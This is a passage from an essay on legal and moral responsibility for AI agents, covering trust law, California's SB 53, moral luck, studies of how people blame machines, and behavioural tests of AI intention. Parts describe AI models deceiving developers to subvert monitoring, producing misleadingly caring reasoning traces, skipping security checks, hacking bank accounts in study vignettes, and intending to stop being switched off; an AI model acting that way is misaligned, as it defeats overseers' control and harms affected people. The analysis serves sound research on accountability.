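Knowing what people chose also won't reveal everything the agent learned. Hilbert cites KORA, a child-safety benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 8% for handling emotional grooming and manipulation, GPT-5.2 scored 90% and GPT-5.4 scored 77%. He concludes that such scores reflect commercial choices. The rise to 90% shows that a developer can do much better, but the later fall could be a side effect of training that nobody chose. Someone would have to examine the developer's records as well as the model to find out whether it was.

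Hilbert also overstates how far the courts have gone. He cites *Mobley v. Workday* when he writes that a company using AI to screen job applicants "was held liable", but the judge had only let the claim go ahead. He discloses that he has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI.

He is more cautious about dividing responsibility among many firms, which he lists as a gap in current law. He suggests the US vaccine-injury fund as one model. About 60% of its awards come through settlements in which the government doesn't find that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund could pay tenants promptly, but its payments wouldn't show which contractor to fine.

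### Giving the agent duties of its own

In *Law-Following AI* (*Fordham Law Review*, 2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues focus on preventing harm before anyone has to pay compensation for it. They want developers to design AI agents that refuse to break important laws, at least in high-stakes work such as government. The agent would be a "legal actor", with duties but no rights of its own. They compare it to a knife that could detect that it was about to be used for murder and retract its blade. They think it would be reasonable to require such a knife to retract, if one existed.

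People break many laws only if they have a particular state of mind, which makes those laws difficult to apply to AI agents. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to handle this. A court could presume that an agent "knows" any information in its prompt. It could read the agent's reasoning, although they warn that innocent-looking reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Researchers may eventually be able to inspect the model's internal workings. A court could weigh all this evidence together, as it might when inferring a company's state of mind.

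Their boldest suggestion is to drop the mental element. For example, if a law prohibits making false statements to obtain property, an agent that never makes a false statement for that purpose complies, whatever is going on inside it. Its designers can aim for that without a theory of machine minds.

However, whenever a tenant fools the housing agent with a convincing forged payslip, the agent makes a false statement to obtain money. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipate a similar problem and suggest asking whether a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. This makes it a test of conduct, close to the reasonable care that Ayres and Balkin would require of the people behind the software.

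This is a sensible target for a designer, who wants to reduce false claims rather than decide whom to punish. Prosecutors who suspect the contractor's manager of ordering the forgeries would still have to prove what the manager knew. Applying the same law against false statements could therefore require evidence about state of mind in the manager's trial but not in the agent's design specification.

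Obeying the law is also a low standard, since an agent that files incomplete claims all day may break no law. The duty of loyalty that O'Keefe and colleagues describe is owed to the agent's principal, here the contractor, so it gives the tenant little protection.

### What a trustee owes to beneficiaries

Trust law protects people in the tenant's position. A trustee controls property that in effect belongs to someone else, the beneficiary, who often can't see what the trustee is doing. Courts responded by imposing a duty of prudence and a separate duty of loyalty, which they test in different ways.

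A trustee's prudence is a matter of conduct. Under the Uniform Prudent Investor Act (1994), which nearly every US state has adopted in some form, courts judge a trustee's decision by the facts at the time and "not by hindsight". They also look at the whole portfolio, so one failed investment doesn't necessarily mean the trustee did anything wrong. If trustees had to repay every loss, they would have a strong reason to keep everything in the safest assets, and beneficiaries would lose the growth that riskier investments can bring.

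Results still matter once a beneficiary asks for compensation. In *Nestle v National Westminster Bank* (1992), a woman inherited a family trust worth about £269,000 and argued that good management would have made it worth over £1 million. The bank had misunderstood its own investment powers and hadn't reviewed the investments regularly. England's Court of Appeal criticised the bank but ruled against her because she couldn't prove that its mistakes had left her worse off. The judges could assess whether the bank had done its job from its conduct, but they also needed evidence of results to decide whether it owed her money.

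The duty of *loyalty* is much stricter, as *Boardman v. Phipps* shows. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided the case in late 1966 (the official report is dated 1967). Tom Boardman was solicitor to a family trust that owned 8,000 of a textile company's 30,000 shares. He and Tom Phipps, one of the beneficiaries, thought the company was badly run. The trust couldn't buy more shares without a court's approval, and the trustee in charge didn't want to. So the two men bought most of the remaining shares with their own money, using information they had obtained while representing the trust.

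The two men took control of the company, sold some of its assets, and made about £47,000 for the trust and £75,000 for themselves. Another beneficiary then sued for their profit. The Lords accepted that both men had acted honestly, but ruled by three votes to two that they had to hand over the profit, minus a generous allowance for their work.

They would have passed nearly any test of aims, results or skill. The majority worried instead that the trustees might have asked Boardman whether to seek a court's permission to buy the shares, and he would have had a personal stake in the answer. Lord Upjohn, who dissented, thought this danger was unreal because the trust was never going to buy the shares.

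The loyalty rule protects beneficiaries' ability to rely on advice they can't check. If courts excused trustees who acted honestly, they would depend heavily on what those trustees said about their own motives. If courts excused trustees whose conduct made money for the trust, they would have to work out whether the trust might have done better with impartial advice. Taking away the trustee's profit avoids both inquiries and leaves the trustee with much less to gain from disloyalty.

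Langbein (2005), in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty*, argues that this is too strict. He says the rule developed when courts were poor at establishing facts, and that a trustee should now have a defence if they can prove that the deal was in the beneficiary's best interest. Boardman might well have kept his money under Langbein's proposal. Loyalty would still differ from prudence, because the trustee would have to prove the case.

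A single test for both duties would either make trustees too cautious about investing or leave beneficiaries, who usually know less than trustees, to find out what was wrong with a deal that looked reasonable.

Suppose the housing agent recommends a loan to cover a tenant's deposit, and the lender secretly pays the contractor $50. The loan may be a good one, and the agent's reasoning may mention only the tenant's needs. Under the strict rule, the contractor would hand over the $50 unless the tenant had given informed consent. Most contractors aren't trustees and don't owe that duty, but a city could write it into its contracts. The duty would be easier to enforce than a ban on biased recommendations, because an auditor can find a payment much more easily than its influence on a model.

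### Several tests in one statute

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025), which applies to developers of the most powerful AI models, uses several of these tests at once. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (the law firm Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). According to a California State Assembly analysis, it takes a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

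Developers must report four kinds of *critical safety incident* to the state:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour don't count.

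The first three require actual harm, while the rule on deception requires none. The difference makes sense if the report is meant to warn people. A model that has deceived its developer is worth knowing about before it hurts anyone, just as the police would want to know about the caretaker who blocked a vent while his tenant was on holiday. But the Act requires a report only when the deception also increases the danger.

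The Act also requires a developer to report an incident, normally within 15 days, whether or not the developer did anything wrong. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million for breaches such as failing to report or failing to follow their own published safety framework. A company could therefore report a deceptive model promptly and owe no fine under the Act.

The definition of *catastrophic risk* mixes the tests further. It covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of several things, such as evade its developer's control or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human".

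That comparison is hard to apply. If an AI agent running a hospital's power supply cut the electricity and 60 patients died, the state would have to imagine a human doing the same thing. A human who did it to kill the patients would be a murderer, but one who misread a meter would not, and the Act doesn't settle which human the state should imagine. If the state imagines one with the agent's aims and knowledge, it needs evidence of functional intention. If it ignores the mental element, any act that kills someone could count as murder, and the word would add very little.

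O'Keefe and colleagues cite a 2025 Rhode Island bill that would have made some developers strictly liable when a model harmed outsiders through conduct that would be negligent, tortious or criminal in "an adult human of sound mind". Both this bill and SB 53 compare the model with a human, but the bill would have used the comparison to help decide who pays for harm, while SB 53 uses it to help decide which risks a developer must assess and report.

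### Can the contractor choose the kindest evidence?

With several tests, the contractor could pick whichever one it passes. If tenants aren't getting paid, it can produce reasoning traces that show concern for them. If the traces look bad, it can point to the payments. If both look bad, it can show that the agent completed every item on the checklist. A single test might be crude, but everyone would know which test applied.

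The best reply is that the question fixes the evidence in advance. Boardman couldn't answer a claim about loyalty by pointing to the trust's profits, however large they were. The beneficiary had chosen the question by deciding what to sue for. The housing office could do something similar by putting a table like this in its contract before the agent files a single claim:

| Decision | Evidence that counts | Evidence that doesn't |
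|---|---|---|
| Compensate the tenant | Whether the tenant qualified, and what the bad filing cost | What the agent was aiming at |
| Fine the contractor | What it knew, tested and did about earlier refusals | Whether one careless claim happened to succeed |
| Change or withdraw the agent | How it handles claims with missing papers | The share of routine claims that succeed |
| Recover a commission | Whether the contractor took one without the tenant's consent | Whether the tenant got a good deal |

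The contractor might still hide or destroy the relevant records. Yao proposes requiring whoever controls the logging system to keep tamper-evident logs. If the logs are missing, selective or self-serving, a court could draw an adverse inference, assuming that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that should have kept it. Gervais and Nay would allow similar inferences when a defendant controls a system but can't reconstruct what it did.

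That deals with missing records better than with flattering ones. A contractor could preserve a complete trace that was still misleading because the model had learned to sound caring. The office would therefore want some evidence that the contractor didn't produce, such as the office's own list of refused claims or the results of its own tests.

Even if the contractor were honest and kept perfect records, the office would still face some decisions that need several kinds of evidence. Renewing the contract, for example, depends on payments, safety, honesty and price. A table can exclude irrelevant evidence, but it can't show how many paid claims should make up for one forged payslip. Economists have studied how to combine imperfect signals of performance, and their answer depends partly on how people behave once they know what will count.

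A contract also cannot make officials forget what they have seen. An official who has just read a tenant's eviction notice may find it hard to judge the contractor's precautions as if the claim had been paid.

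## Should luck change the verdict?

The official may be right to let the eviction notice count. Most people judge carelessness more harshly when it ends badly, and philosophers disagree about whether they should. More evidence wouldn't settle the argument, because two people could read the same logs, know which tenants got paid, and still disagree about whether an unlucky agent did worse than a lucky one.

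The case against counting luck rests on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the *control principle*. It holds that we can judge people morally for something only to the extent that it depends on factors they control. Two people therefore shouldn't get different verdicts if they differ only in things they couldn't control. The principle would explain why we accept "he was pushed" as a good excuse.

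In the housing example, the agent whose claim was refused and the agent whose claim went to a lenient clerk both left out the payslips. Only the clerk's decision separates them, so they deserve the same verdict under the control principle.

### The same mistake with a worse ending

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *Moral Luck* (1979) that we find it compelling that people should be judged only for what they can control, but we constantly break this principle. A driver who hasn't had his brakes checked recently would normally blame himself only a little. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop in time, he will blame himself for a death, although he was no more negligent and had no control over the child. Similarly, a would-be killer gets a lighter sentence if a bird happens to fly into the bullet's path.

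Nagel points out that we can say what our verdict would be for each outcome before we know the result, which suggests that these reactions are more than passing emotions. A parent who has left a baby in the bath with the water running knows, while still rushing up the stairs, that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned and have merely been careless if not.

Bernard Williams, who introduced the term "moral luck", used the example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams called *agent-regret*, which a bystander doesn't feel, and may want to make amends. Williams also imagined an artist who leaves his family to paint, and thought that success could justify the choice, though nobody could have established that justification beforehand.

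Luck affects intentions too, so judging only intentions doesn't remove it from the verdict. Nagel observes that a man who led a quiet life in Argentina might have become a concentration camp officer if he hadn't left Germany on business in 1930. People don't choose their temperaments either. If we discount everything people don't control, there may be nothing left to judge.

An AI agent would reach that point immediately, because it didn't choose its training, instructions or claims. But this matters only if we want to blame the agent, and a contractor can conclude that its agent is bad at filing without blaming it.

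### What a bad result adds

Some philosophers think that results matter only as evidence. We rarely know how committed a killer was, and success is a fallible sign of a serious plan. If we knew that two attackers had the same intentions and commitment, we would have no reason to treat them differently.

This account explains well what the contractor can learn from a refusal. The refusal is a reason to open the log, but once the log shows that the payslips were missing, the clerk's decision adds no evidence about the agent. The account fits the parent on the stairs less well, because the parent already knows exactly how careless they were and still thinks that everything depends on what happens to the baby.

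Michael Zimmerman would reply that the parent has confused how much people are responsible for with how blameworthy they are. A successful killer is responsible for a death and an unsuccessful one isn't, but in Zimmerman's view both are equally blameworthy. Susan Wolf adds that decent people accept some responsibility for what they cause, even beyond what justice requires. Her view fits with Honoré's idea that people may owe something for a harm without deserving blame. Critics answer that we think the unlucky driver is more to blame, and don't merely hope he will reproach himself more.

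Zimmerman argues that if luck in circumstances doesn't count either, the man in Argentina may be as blameworthy as the camp officer he would have become. Many people find that hard to believe about a human who has never hurt anybody, but a careful tester already judges software this way. An agent that would drop every claim lacking payslips needs fixing, even if no such claim has arrived yet.

Others reject the control principle. Michael Moore argues that in ordinary speech "luck" means something freakish. A gunman who hits his target isn't lucky just because no hurricane blew the bullet aside, and he controlled the shot in any normal sense. Moore thinks we resent people more when they cause harm because they really are more blameworthy. Hartman's *In Defense of Moral Luck* argues that luck in results can partly determine how much blame someone deserves.

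Matthew Talbert objects to the view that causing a death adds to a person's blame. Suppose two assassins shoot a victim, and either bullet alone would have killed him. In a second case, it takes both bullets to kill him. Theories of causation differ on which case gives each assassin the larger share in the death. But switching from one theory to another wouldn't lead anyone to judge the assassins more or less wicked. If how much someone contributes to a death doesn't affect their blame, it is hard to see why the death itself should.

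I think Talbert is right about blame, though his argument leaves open what the assassins are responsible for, and so what they might owe.

### The doctor who gambled and won

We can also ask whether somebody chose well, leaving blame aside. David Enoch gives the example of a basketball coach who must pick a player to take the last shot of a tied game. We can assess her choice from what she knew at the time, and Enoch thinks this assessment predicts her future choices better than the score does.

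A medical case in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson, 1991) shows how much the quality of a choice can differ from the quality of its result. A doctor is treating a patient for a skin complaint that is unpleasant but not dangerous. Drug A will certainly relieve the complaint but not quite cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, but nobody can tell which is which.

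Suppose that partial relief is worth 80, a complete cure is worth 100 and death is worth −1,000, which is probably too mild for a death from treating a rash. The expected value of choosing B or C is

$$0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times (-1000) = -450$$

Drug A is worth 80, so the doctor should prescribe it. Prescribing drug B would be a terrible decision even if the patient recovered, which is the best possible result.

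The case is awkward for actual-outcome consequentialism. The doctor knows that A won't have the best result of the three drugs, so she knows that prescribing it is wrong by that theory, yet she should prescribe it anyway. If the theory is only for judging acts afterwards, neither the doctor nor the people who train her can learn from it what a good doctor does. Jackson, who is also a consequentialist, judges choices by their probable results.

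The numbers also show when a gamble becomes reasonable. If the doctor thinks that B is the cure with probability *q*, she should choose it only if

$$100q - 1000(1-q) > 80 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q > \frac{1080}{1100} \approx 98.2\%$$

A test that identified the cure would improve the result by 20 compared with drug A, so she should order one if its drawbacks amount to less than that. An agent in a similar position should spend a little time finding out more before it takes the risk.

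Ranking doctors by their best results wrongly places lucky gamblers above cautious doctors. Suppose 100 doctors prescribe A and 100 gamble, with one patient each. About 50 gamblers would score 100 and rank above everyone else. After five patients each, about three gamblers would still have perfect records and outrank every cautious doctor. A firm that tries out many AI agents and keeps whichever did best could make the same mistake.

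### Punishment by lottery

Criminal law in many places punishes a completed crime more than a failed attempt, which seems to reward good luck too. David Lewis tried to make sense of this in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989). He imagined two men, Dee and Dum, who each shoot at an enemy with equal malice and effort. If one kills and the other misses, why should the one who missed get a lighter sentence?

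Lewis suggests that the practice works like a lottery. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), a set of course notes, divides the lottery into three steps:

1. The criminal enters by attempting the crime.
2. Luck decides whether the bullet hits.
3. A hit brings the harsher penalty and a miss brings the milder one.

On this view, the law gives Dee and Dum the same punishment by exposing both to the same risk of a harsh sentence. A judge could do this openly by convicting both men and drawing lots. Under existing practice, chance decides the sentence earlier, when the gun goes off.

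The obvious objection to a penal lottery is that one of two equally guilty men spends longer in prison. Pomona College's *Punishment lottery* compares them with people who buy ordinary lottery tickets and can't complain of unfairness when they lose. This is a decent reply because both men chose to shoot. It is harder to answer a student's objection in Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2019* (2019) that Lewis may have shown a penal lottery is acceptable but hasn't given a reason to want one. Saving money on prisons wouldn't be enough, because the state could save just as much by holding a lottery among successful criminals.

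The odds in this lottery do depend on something relevant, namely how dangerous the attempt was. Suppose murder carries 20 years and attempted murder 8. Someone whose plan has a 90% chance of working faces an expected sentence of 18.8 years, while someone whose plan has a 10% chance faces 9.2.

A regulator that fines contractors only after harm runs a similar lottery. If skipping a safety test creates a 1% chance of harm and a $1 million fine, the expected fine is $10,000. A large contractor that takes thousands of such risks will pay roughly the expected total, so chance hardly matters. A small contractor with only $50,000 to lose faces an expected loss of $500, and might reasonably decide the test isn't worth the money.

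### How people judge bad luck

Psychologists use the term *outcome bias* for letting a result change one's view of a decision made before anyone knew the result. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey described cases such as a surgeon deciding whether to perform a risky operation with a known chance of success. People rated the decision worse if they read that the patient had died than if they read that the patient had survived, although the surgeon had the same information in both versions.

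Experts also let luck affect their judgments. Gauriot and Page (2019) found that coaches and journalists rated footballers higher for a whole match if a shot that hit the post went in than if it bounced out.

People also take intentions into account. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) used short stories that separately varied what a character wanted, what she believed would happen and whether she caused harm. People judged wrongness mainly by her desires and beliefs, but their judgements of punishment also depended on the harm. They therefore seem to use different criteria for wrongness and punishment, much as courts separate fault from damages.

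The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes more recent work by Kneer and Machery, in which people who compared a harmless version of a story with a harmful one tended to blame both characters equally. People who read only one version gave more blame when harm had occurred, almost entirely because they assumed that the character in the harmful story had been more negligent. The official with the eviction notice could make the same mistake by inferring carelessness from the harm.

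### When a machine has the accident

Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, tested whether people apply the same standards to software. They randomly assigned 5,904 people in the United States to read about actions by either a human or a machine. In one story, a tsunami is approaching a town, and the human or machine in charge can either save half the people for certain or try to save everyone with a 50% chance of success. Both options have the same expected number of survivors.

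When the attempt to save everyone failed, people judged the machine more harshly than the human. Across the group of accident scenarios that includes this story, people on average rated the human slightly better than morally neutral and the machine slightly worse. They seemed to give the human credit for trying. People judged humans more harshly than machines for biased hiring and admissions decisions, so the difference wasn't a general dislike of machines.

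Hidalgo and colleagues summarise their results by saying that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. To support this, they fitted a model to more than 27,000 responses. It predicts how wrong people will think an act is (*W*) from how harmful (*H*) and how intentional (*I*) they think it is, with each rating running from 0 to 1. Leaving out the constants, the basic version gives

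$$W_{\text{machine}} = 0.345H - 0.168I + 0.303HI$$

$$W_{\text{human}} = 0.182H - 0.163I + 0.513HI$$

If an act seems wholly unintentional, going from no harm to extreme harm raises its judged wrongness by 0.345 when a machine did it but by only 0.182 when a human did. If the act seems fully intentional, the same change adds about 0.65 for a machine and 0.70 for a human. Perceived intention therefore increases the effect of harm for both, but much more for humans.

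The slogan exaggerates this. In his Scientific American article *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Hidalgo goes further and describes intent as irrelevant when people judge machines, which doesn't fit the 0.303 in his own model. Harm by itself explained over 40% of the variation in judgements of both humans and machines, while intention by itself explained at most 2%. A more accurate summary would be that people judge everyone by harm and excuse humans more readily for accidents.

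The model also can't cleanly separate the effect of the actor being a machine from the effects of perceived harm and intention, because telling people that the actor was a machine changed how harmful and intentional they thought the act was. Hidalgo and colleagues admit this and call their approach a "heroic assumption". The direct comparisons between humans and machines are still fairly trustworthy because of the random assignment, at least for Americans reading short stories.

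#### Making the machine seem more human

A later paper, *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022), tested explanations for this difference in an experiment with 625 valid responses from people in the UK. Each participant read about an actor called Alice, who was either a human or one of four machines. The machines' descriptions differed by a few words about whether they could plan and act (*agency*) and whether they could feel (*experience*).

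Machines with more agency were judged more like humans, while experience made no robust difference. For an accident that people see as extremely harmful but wholly unintentional, Zhang and colleagues' simplified equations predict a wrongness of 0.58 for a machine with low agency, 0.41 for one with high agency and 0.37 for a human. These figures are only a rough guide, because they rely on extreme values of perceived harm and intent, and the equations leave out effects that weren't significant in both versions of the analysis.

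Zhang and colleagues warn that a marketing team could exploit this by changing how it describes a machine. A contractor whose agent had just lost a tenant's file might start calling the agent an autonomous planner.

#### Who gets the blame?

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) looked at how people divide blame between software and the humans around it. In most of its five studies, a user asks an AI system to make money and the system hacks into bank accounts. Participants rated blame from 0 to 100.

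| Who chose the hacking? | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to hack | 87 | 47 |
| The AI chose it to meet the user's goal | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

People blamed whoever chose to hack the banks. But when the researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human decided on the hacking, the human's blame rating was 94, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same choice. People seem to hold humans to a stricter standard for deliberate wrongdoing, which fits Hidalgo and colleagues' results.

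Other changes to the story also shifted blame. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as a language model plus a separate tool that carried out its plans, blame for the user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28, even though the user's actions were the same. Adding a developer who had skipped safety tests also reduced blame for that user, but left judgements of the AI largely unchanged.

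Every story in these studies ended with stolen money, so the studies can't show how much the blame would have fallen if the bank had stopped the transfers, which is the comparison that matters most for moral luck.

### What these findings can show

None of this establishes how people ought to judge. Hidalgo and colleagues stress that their book describes how people judge machines and doesn't recommend judging them that way. Majorities have been wrong about many things, and they could be wrong about whether luck should matter.

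The findings can still weaken an argument that relies on people's reactions. Moore's case for moral luck starts from the fact that we resent people who cause harm more than those who don't. If Kneer and Machery are right that this is mostly because we assume the people who cause harm were more careless, our reactions are evidence that carelessness matters but little evidence about luck. Moore could point to the bath example, where we don't have to guess how careless the parent was, but he would then be relying on a much narrower set of reactions.

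It is less clear that people are wrong to excuse a machine with more agency. If a machine really can plan, what it was trying to do is useful evidence about it. But people in the experiment relied on a description of the machine, and in practice the firm under investigation may write that description.

Given these findings, the housing office could also take the easy precaution of asking one official to assess the log before learning whether the tenant got paid, and another to work out what the tenant lost. Showing the first official a similar claim that ended differently might help too, since people seem to judge more fairly when they compare cases directly.

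### Luck over a million runs

The control principle is easier to defend for a contractor's agent than for Nagel's driver, because the agent whose claim was refused and the agent that met the lenient clerk may be copies of the same program. If the contractor changes the program's instructions, the change applies to both copies, and it would make no sense to correct only the one that met the stricter clerk.

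Chance can also affect the agent's own choices. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same agent, given identical claims, might attach the payslips on Monday and forget them on Tuesday. Nagel mentions Joel Feinberg's similar point that a coughing fit can interfere with a decision as easily as with the path of a bullet. It is hard to say whether Tuesday's mistake was the agent's fault or its bad luck. The contractor doesn't have to decide, because it can measure and reduce how often the agent forgets.

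Over many runs, results become a much better guide to the quality of an agent's decisions. A doctor who gambles on a drug that is as likely to kill as to cure might look brilliant after one lucky cure, but an agent that took the same gamble with a thousand patients would kill about 500 of them. Someone who judges by results and someone who judges by decisions would both switch it off.

But averaging removes only the luck that varies from run to run. Suppose the same agent files 100,000 claims in each of two cities and leaves the payslips out of 2% of them. Clerks in one city pay 90% of incomplete claims, and clerks in the other pay 10%. The agent will cause about 200 failures in the lenient city and 1,800 in the strict one. Another million claims wouldn't close the gap, because the luck comes from which city the contractor sent the agent to.

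Rare disasters are a bigger problem. Suppose an agent can save $1 on each run by skipping a security check, but doing so creates a 1 in 2 million chance of a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $5 per run, so the shortcut costs $4 more than it saves. If the agent runs a million times a year, the chance of a year without a disaster is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{2{,}000{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-0.5} \approx 61\%$$

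In about three years out of five, the contractor would see a saving of $1 million and no harm to anyone. It might conclude that a rival that kept the check was wasting money. The chance of having no disasters would fall below 1% after ten years, but few firms will run the same model for that long. They may replace it every year, and each new agent would start with a new shortcut and no record of disasters.

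## Can an AI agent's intention be defined and tested?

An operator that waits for results may not find out for years that its agent has been skipping a security check. It could act much sooner if it knew that the agent was working only to save money. To find that out, it needs a definition of intention that applies to a program.

A definition of an AI agent's intention has to separate what the agent was trying to do from the side effects of its actions. It also has to rely on behaviour, because nobody can yet read an aim directly from the billions of numbers inside a language model.

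### What would make the effort pointless?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that people stop making an effort once they are sure of getting what they wanted from it. By its definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent if that outcome were guaranteed to follow it too. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. She intends their growth because she would stop watering them if they were certain to grow anyway.

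The same test separates aims from side effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but he would have no reason to start it if he were going to get the insurance money anyway. He therefore intended the payout, in the direct sense that Bentham described, but not the damage to the car, although he foresaw both.

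The definition also gives the right answer when an honest attempt ends badly. Ward and colleagues imagine a robot surgeon whose patient will certainly die without an operation and will probably die with one. The robot operates, and the patient dies. The robot didn't intend the death, because a guarantee that the patient would die without surgery wouldn't make withholding it as good as operating. The lost file is similar, since the agent that filed it would gain nothing from a guarantee that the tenant went unpaid.

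Intended outcomes include the steps on the way to a goal. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and run the machine. It may also intend to stop people from switching it off before the coffee is ready, so a harmless final goal can lead to a worrying intermediate one.

### Two agents that file the same claim

Suppose the housing agent can file either a complete claim or a blank form. A complete claim closes the ticket with probability 0.9 and wins payment with probability 0.8. A blank form closes the ticket with probability 0.5 and never wins payment. An agent that values closing the ticket and an agent that values winning payment will both file the complete claim.

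The agent that values closure gets 1 point for a closed ticket and nothing for a payment. The complete claim is worth 0.9 to it and the blank form 0.5. If the ticket would close after a blank form whenever it would have closed after a complete claim, the blank form would also be worth 0.9, so the agent intends closure. If we guarantee the payment instead, the blank form is still worth only 0.5 because this agent gets nothing from payments, so it doesn't intend payment.

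The same sums for an agent that values payment, and for one that values both equally, give these results:

| What the agent values | Complete claim | Blank form | Blank form, closure guaranteed | Blank form, payment guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | 0.9 | 0.5 | **0.9** | 0.5 |
| Payment | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | **0.8** |
| Both | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The agent in the bottom row intends both outcomes, although it takes both guarantees to make the blank form as good as the complete claim. Together they bring the form to 1.7. Ward and colleagues allow for such cases because people often have several reasons for acting. Alice might give to charity to help people, impress her friends and get a tax deduction, but keep her money if she could have only one of these.

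These calculations assume that a payment doesn't itself close the ticket. If it did, an agent whose only goal was to close the ticket might intend the payment as a means of doing so.

### Checking the example against the full definition

The full definition compares the agent's *policy* π (its rule for choosing actions) with an alternative policy π̂. With *U* for the agent's payoff, and slightly simplified, the main condition is

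$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\big[U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\big]$$

The left side is the agent's expected payoff from what it does. The right side is its expected payoff from the alternative if, in a set of circumstances *W*, certain outcomes *Y* turned out as they would have under π. For the agent that values closure, this gives 0.9 ≤ 0.9, so the condition holds.

*Y* and *W* must also be minimal, meaning that removing anything from them would break the inequality. Without this rule, the agent that values closure would count as intending payment too, because guaranteeing both outcomes also makes the blank form worth 0.9. The rule removes payment from *Y* because it makes no difference to that value.

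The rule has a less obvious effect on *W*. Suppose that, out of 100 claims, complete papers would close 90 tickets and blank forms would close 50 of those 90. Blank forms would match complete papers if the other 40 tickets were closed too. Under the full definition, the agent intentionally causes closure only in those 40 cases, since the other 50 tickets would have closed anyway. Ward and colleagues give the example of a recommendation algorithm that is rewarded when people keep watching. If a user falls asleep with the app running, the algorithm gets its reward without having intentionally caused the viewing.

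This is narrower than the everyday idea of trying, because in the everyday sense the agent was trying to close all 100 tickets. The narrower sense helps decide whether the agent deserves credit for a particular payment, but predicting its next move requires the broader one.

An outsider usually doesn't know an agent's payoffs. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which a tester guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always chooses what is best for it, however circumstances change, and prefers its policy to the alternative only when it strictly gains from doing so.

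The housing example depends on that last assumption. Once closure is guaranteed, both filings are worth exactly 0.9, and an agent that kept filing complete claims out of habit would look as if it had never cared about closure. A tester can avoid the tie by making complete claims slightly harder to file. If having to chase payslips lowers the value of a complete claim by 0.05, to 0.85, an agent that wants closure should switch to the blank form.

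The contractor could tell the agent in some trials that the ticket will close at five o'clock whatever it files, and in others that the office has already approved the tenant's rent. An agent that wants the ticket closed should stop chasing payslips in the first case but carry on in the second. An agent that wants the rent paid should do the opposite.

### A coin, a banana and an explosive

Ward and colleagues first applied the test to results from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player must collect a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Other researchers had trained an agent on that version and then put the coin directly in front of it. The agent carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin can't have been a sufficient reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course for the coin, so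 by this test it intended to get the coin.

The coin corresponds to the tenant's payment, and the end of the level corresponds to a closed ticket. If every claim in training included payslips, a developer might reward an agent for payments and end up with one that only closes tickets.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

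In another test, researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It dropped hints about yellow fruit, and stopped when the user mentioned a banana but not when the user mentioned an apple. When the researchers told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey".

In the most useful example from Ward and colleagues, their test went wrong. They asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once the user already knew how. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the extra sentence named the explosive. Or it may have understood them all along, and the explicit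 mention made it put more weight on avoiding harm.

The extra sentence was supposed to guarantee one outcome, but it also gave GPT-4 new information. The ambulance example could have the same problem, because advice about aspirin may seem less risky when paramedics are coming. Telling the housing agent that the rent is approved might lead it to treat the claim as a duplicate. A tester would need control messages that change the wording in similar ways without guaranteeing any outcome the agent might intend.

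Testers also need many trials, because language models choose their words partly at random. Suppose an agent asks for missing payslips 70% of the time, whatever anyone tells it. The chance that two runs will differ is

$$2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 42\%$$

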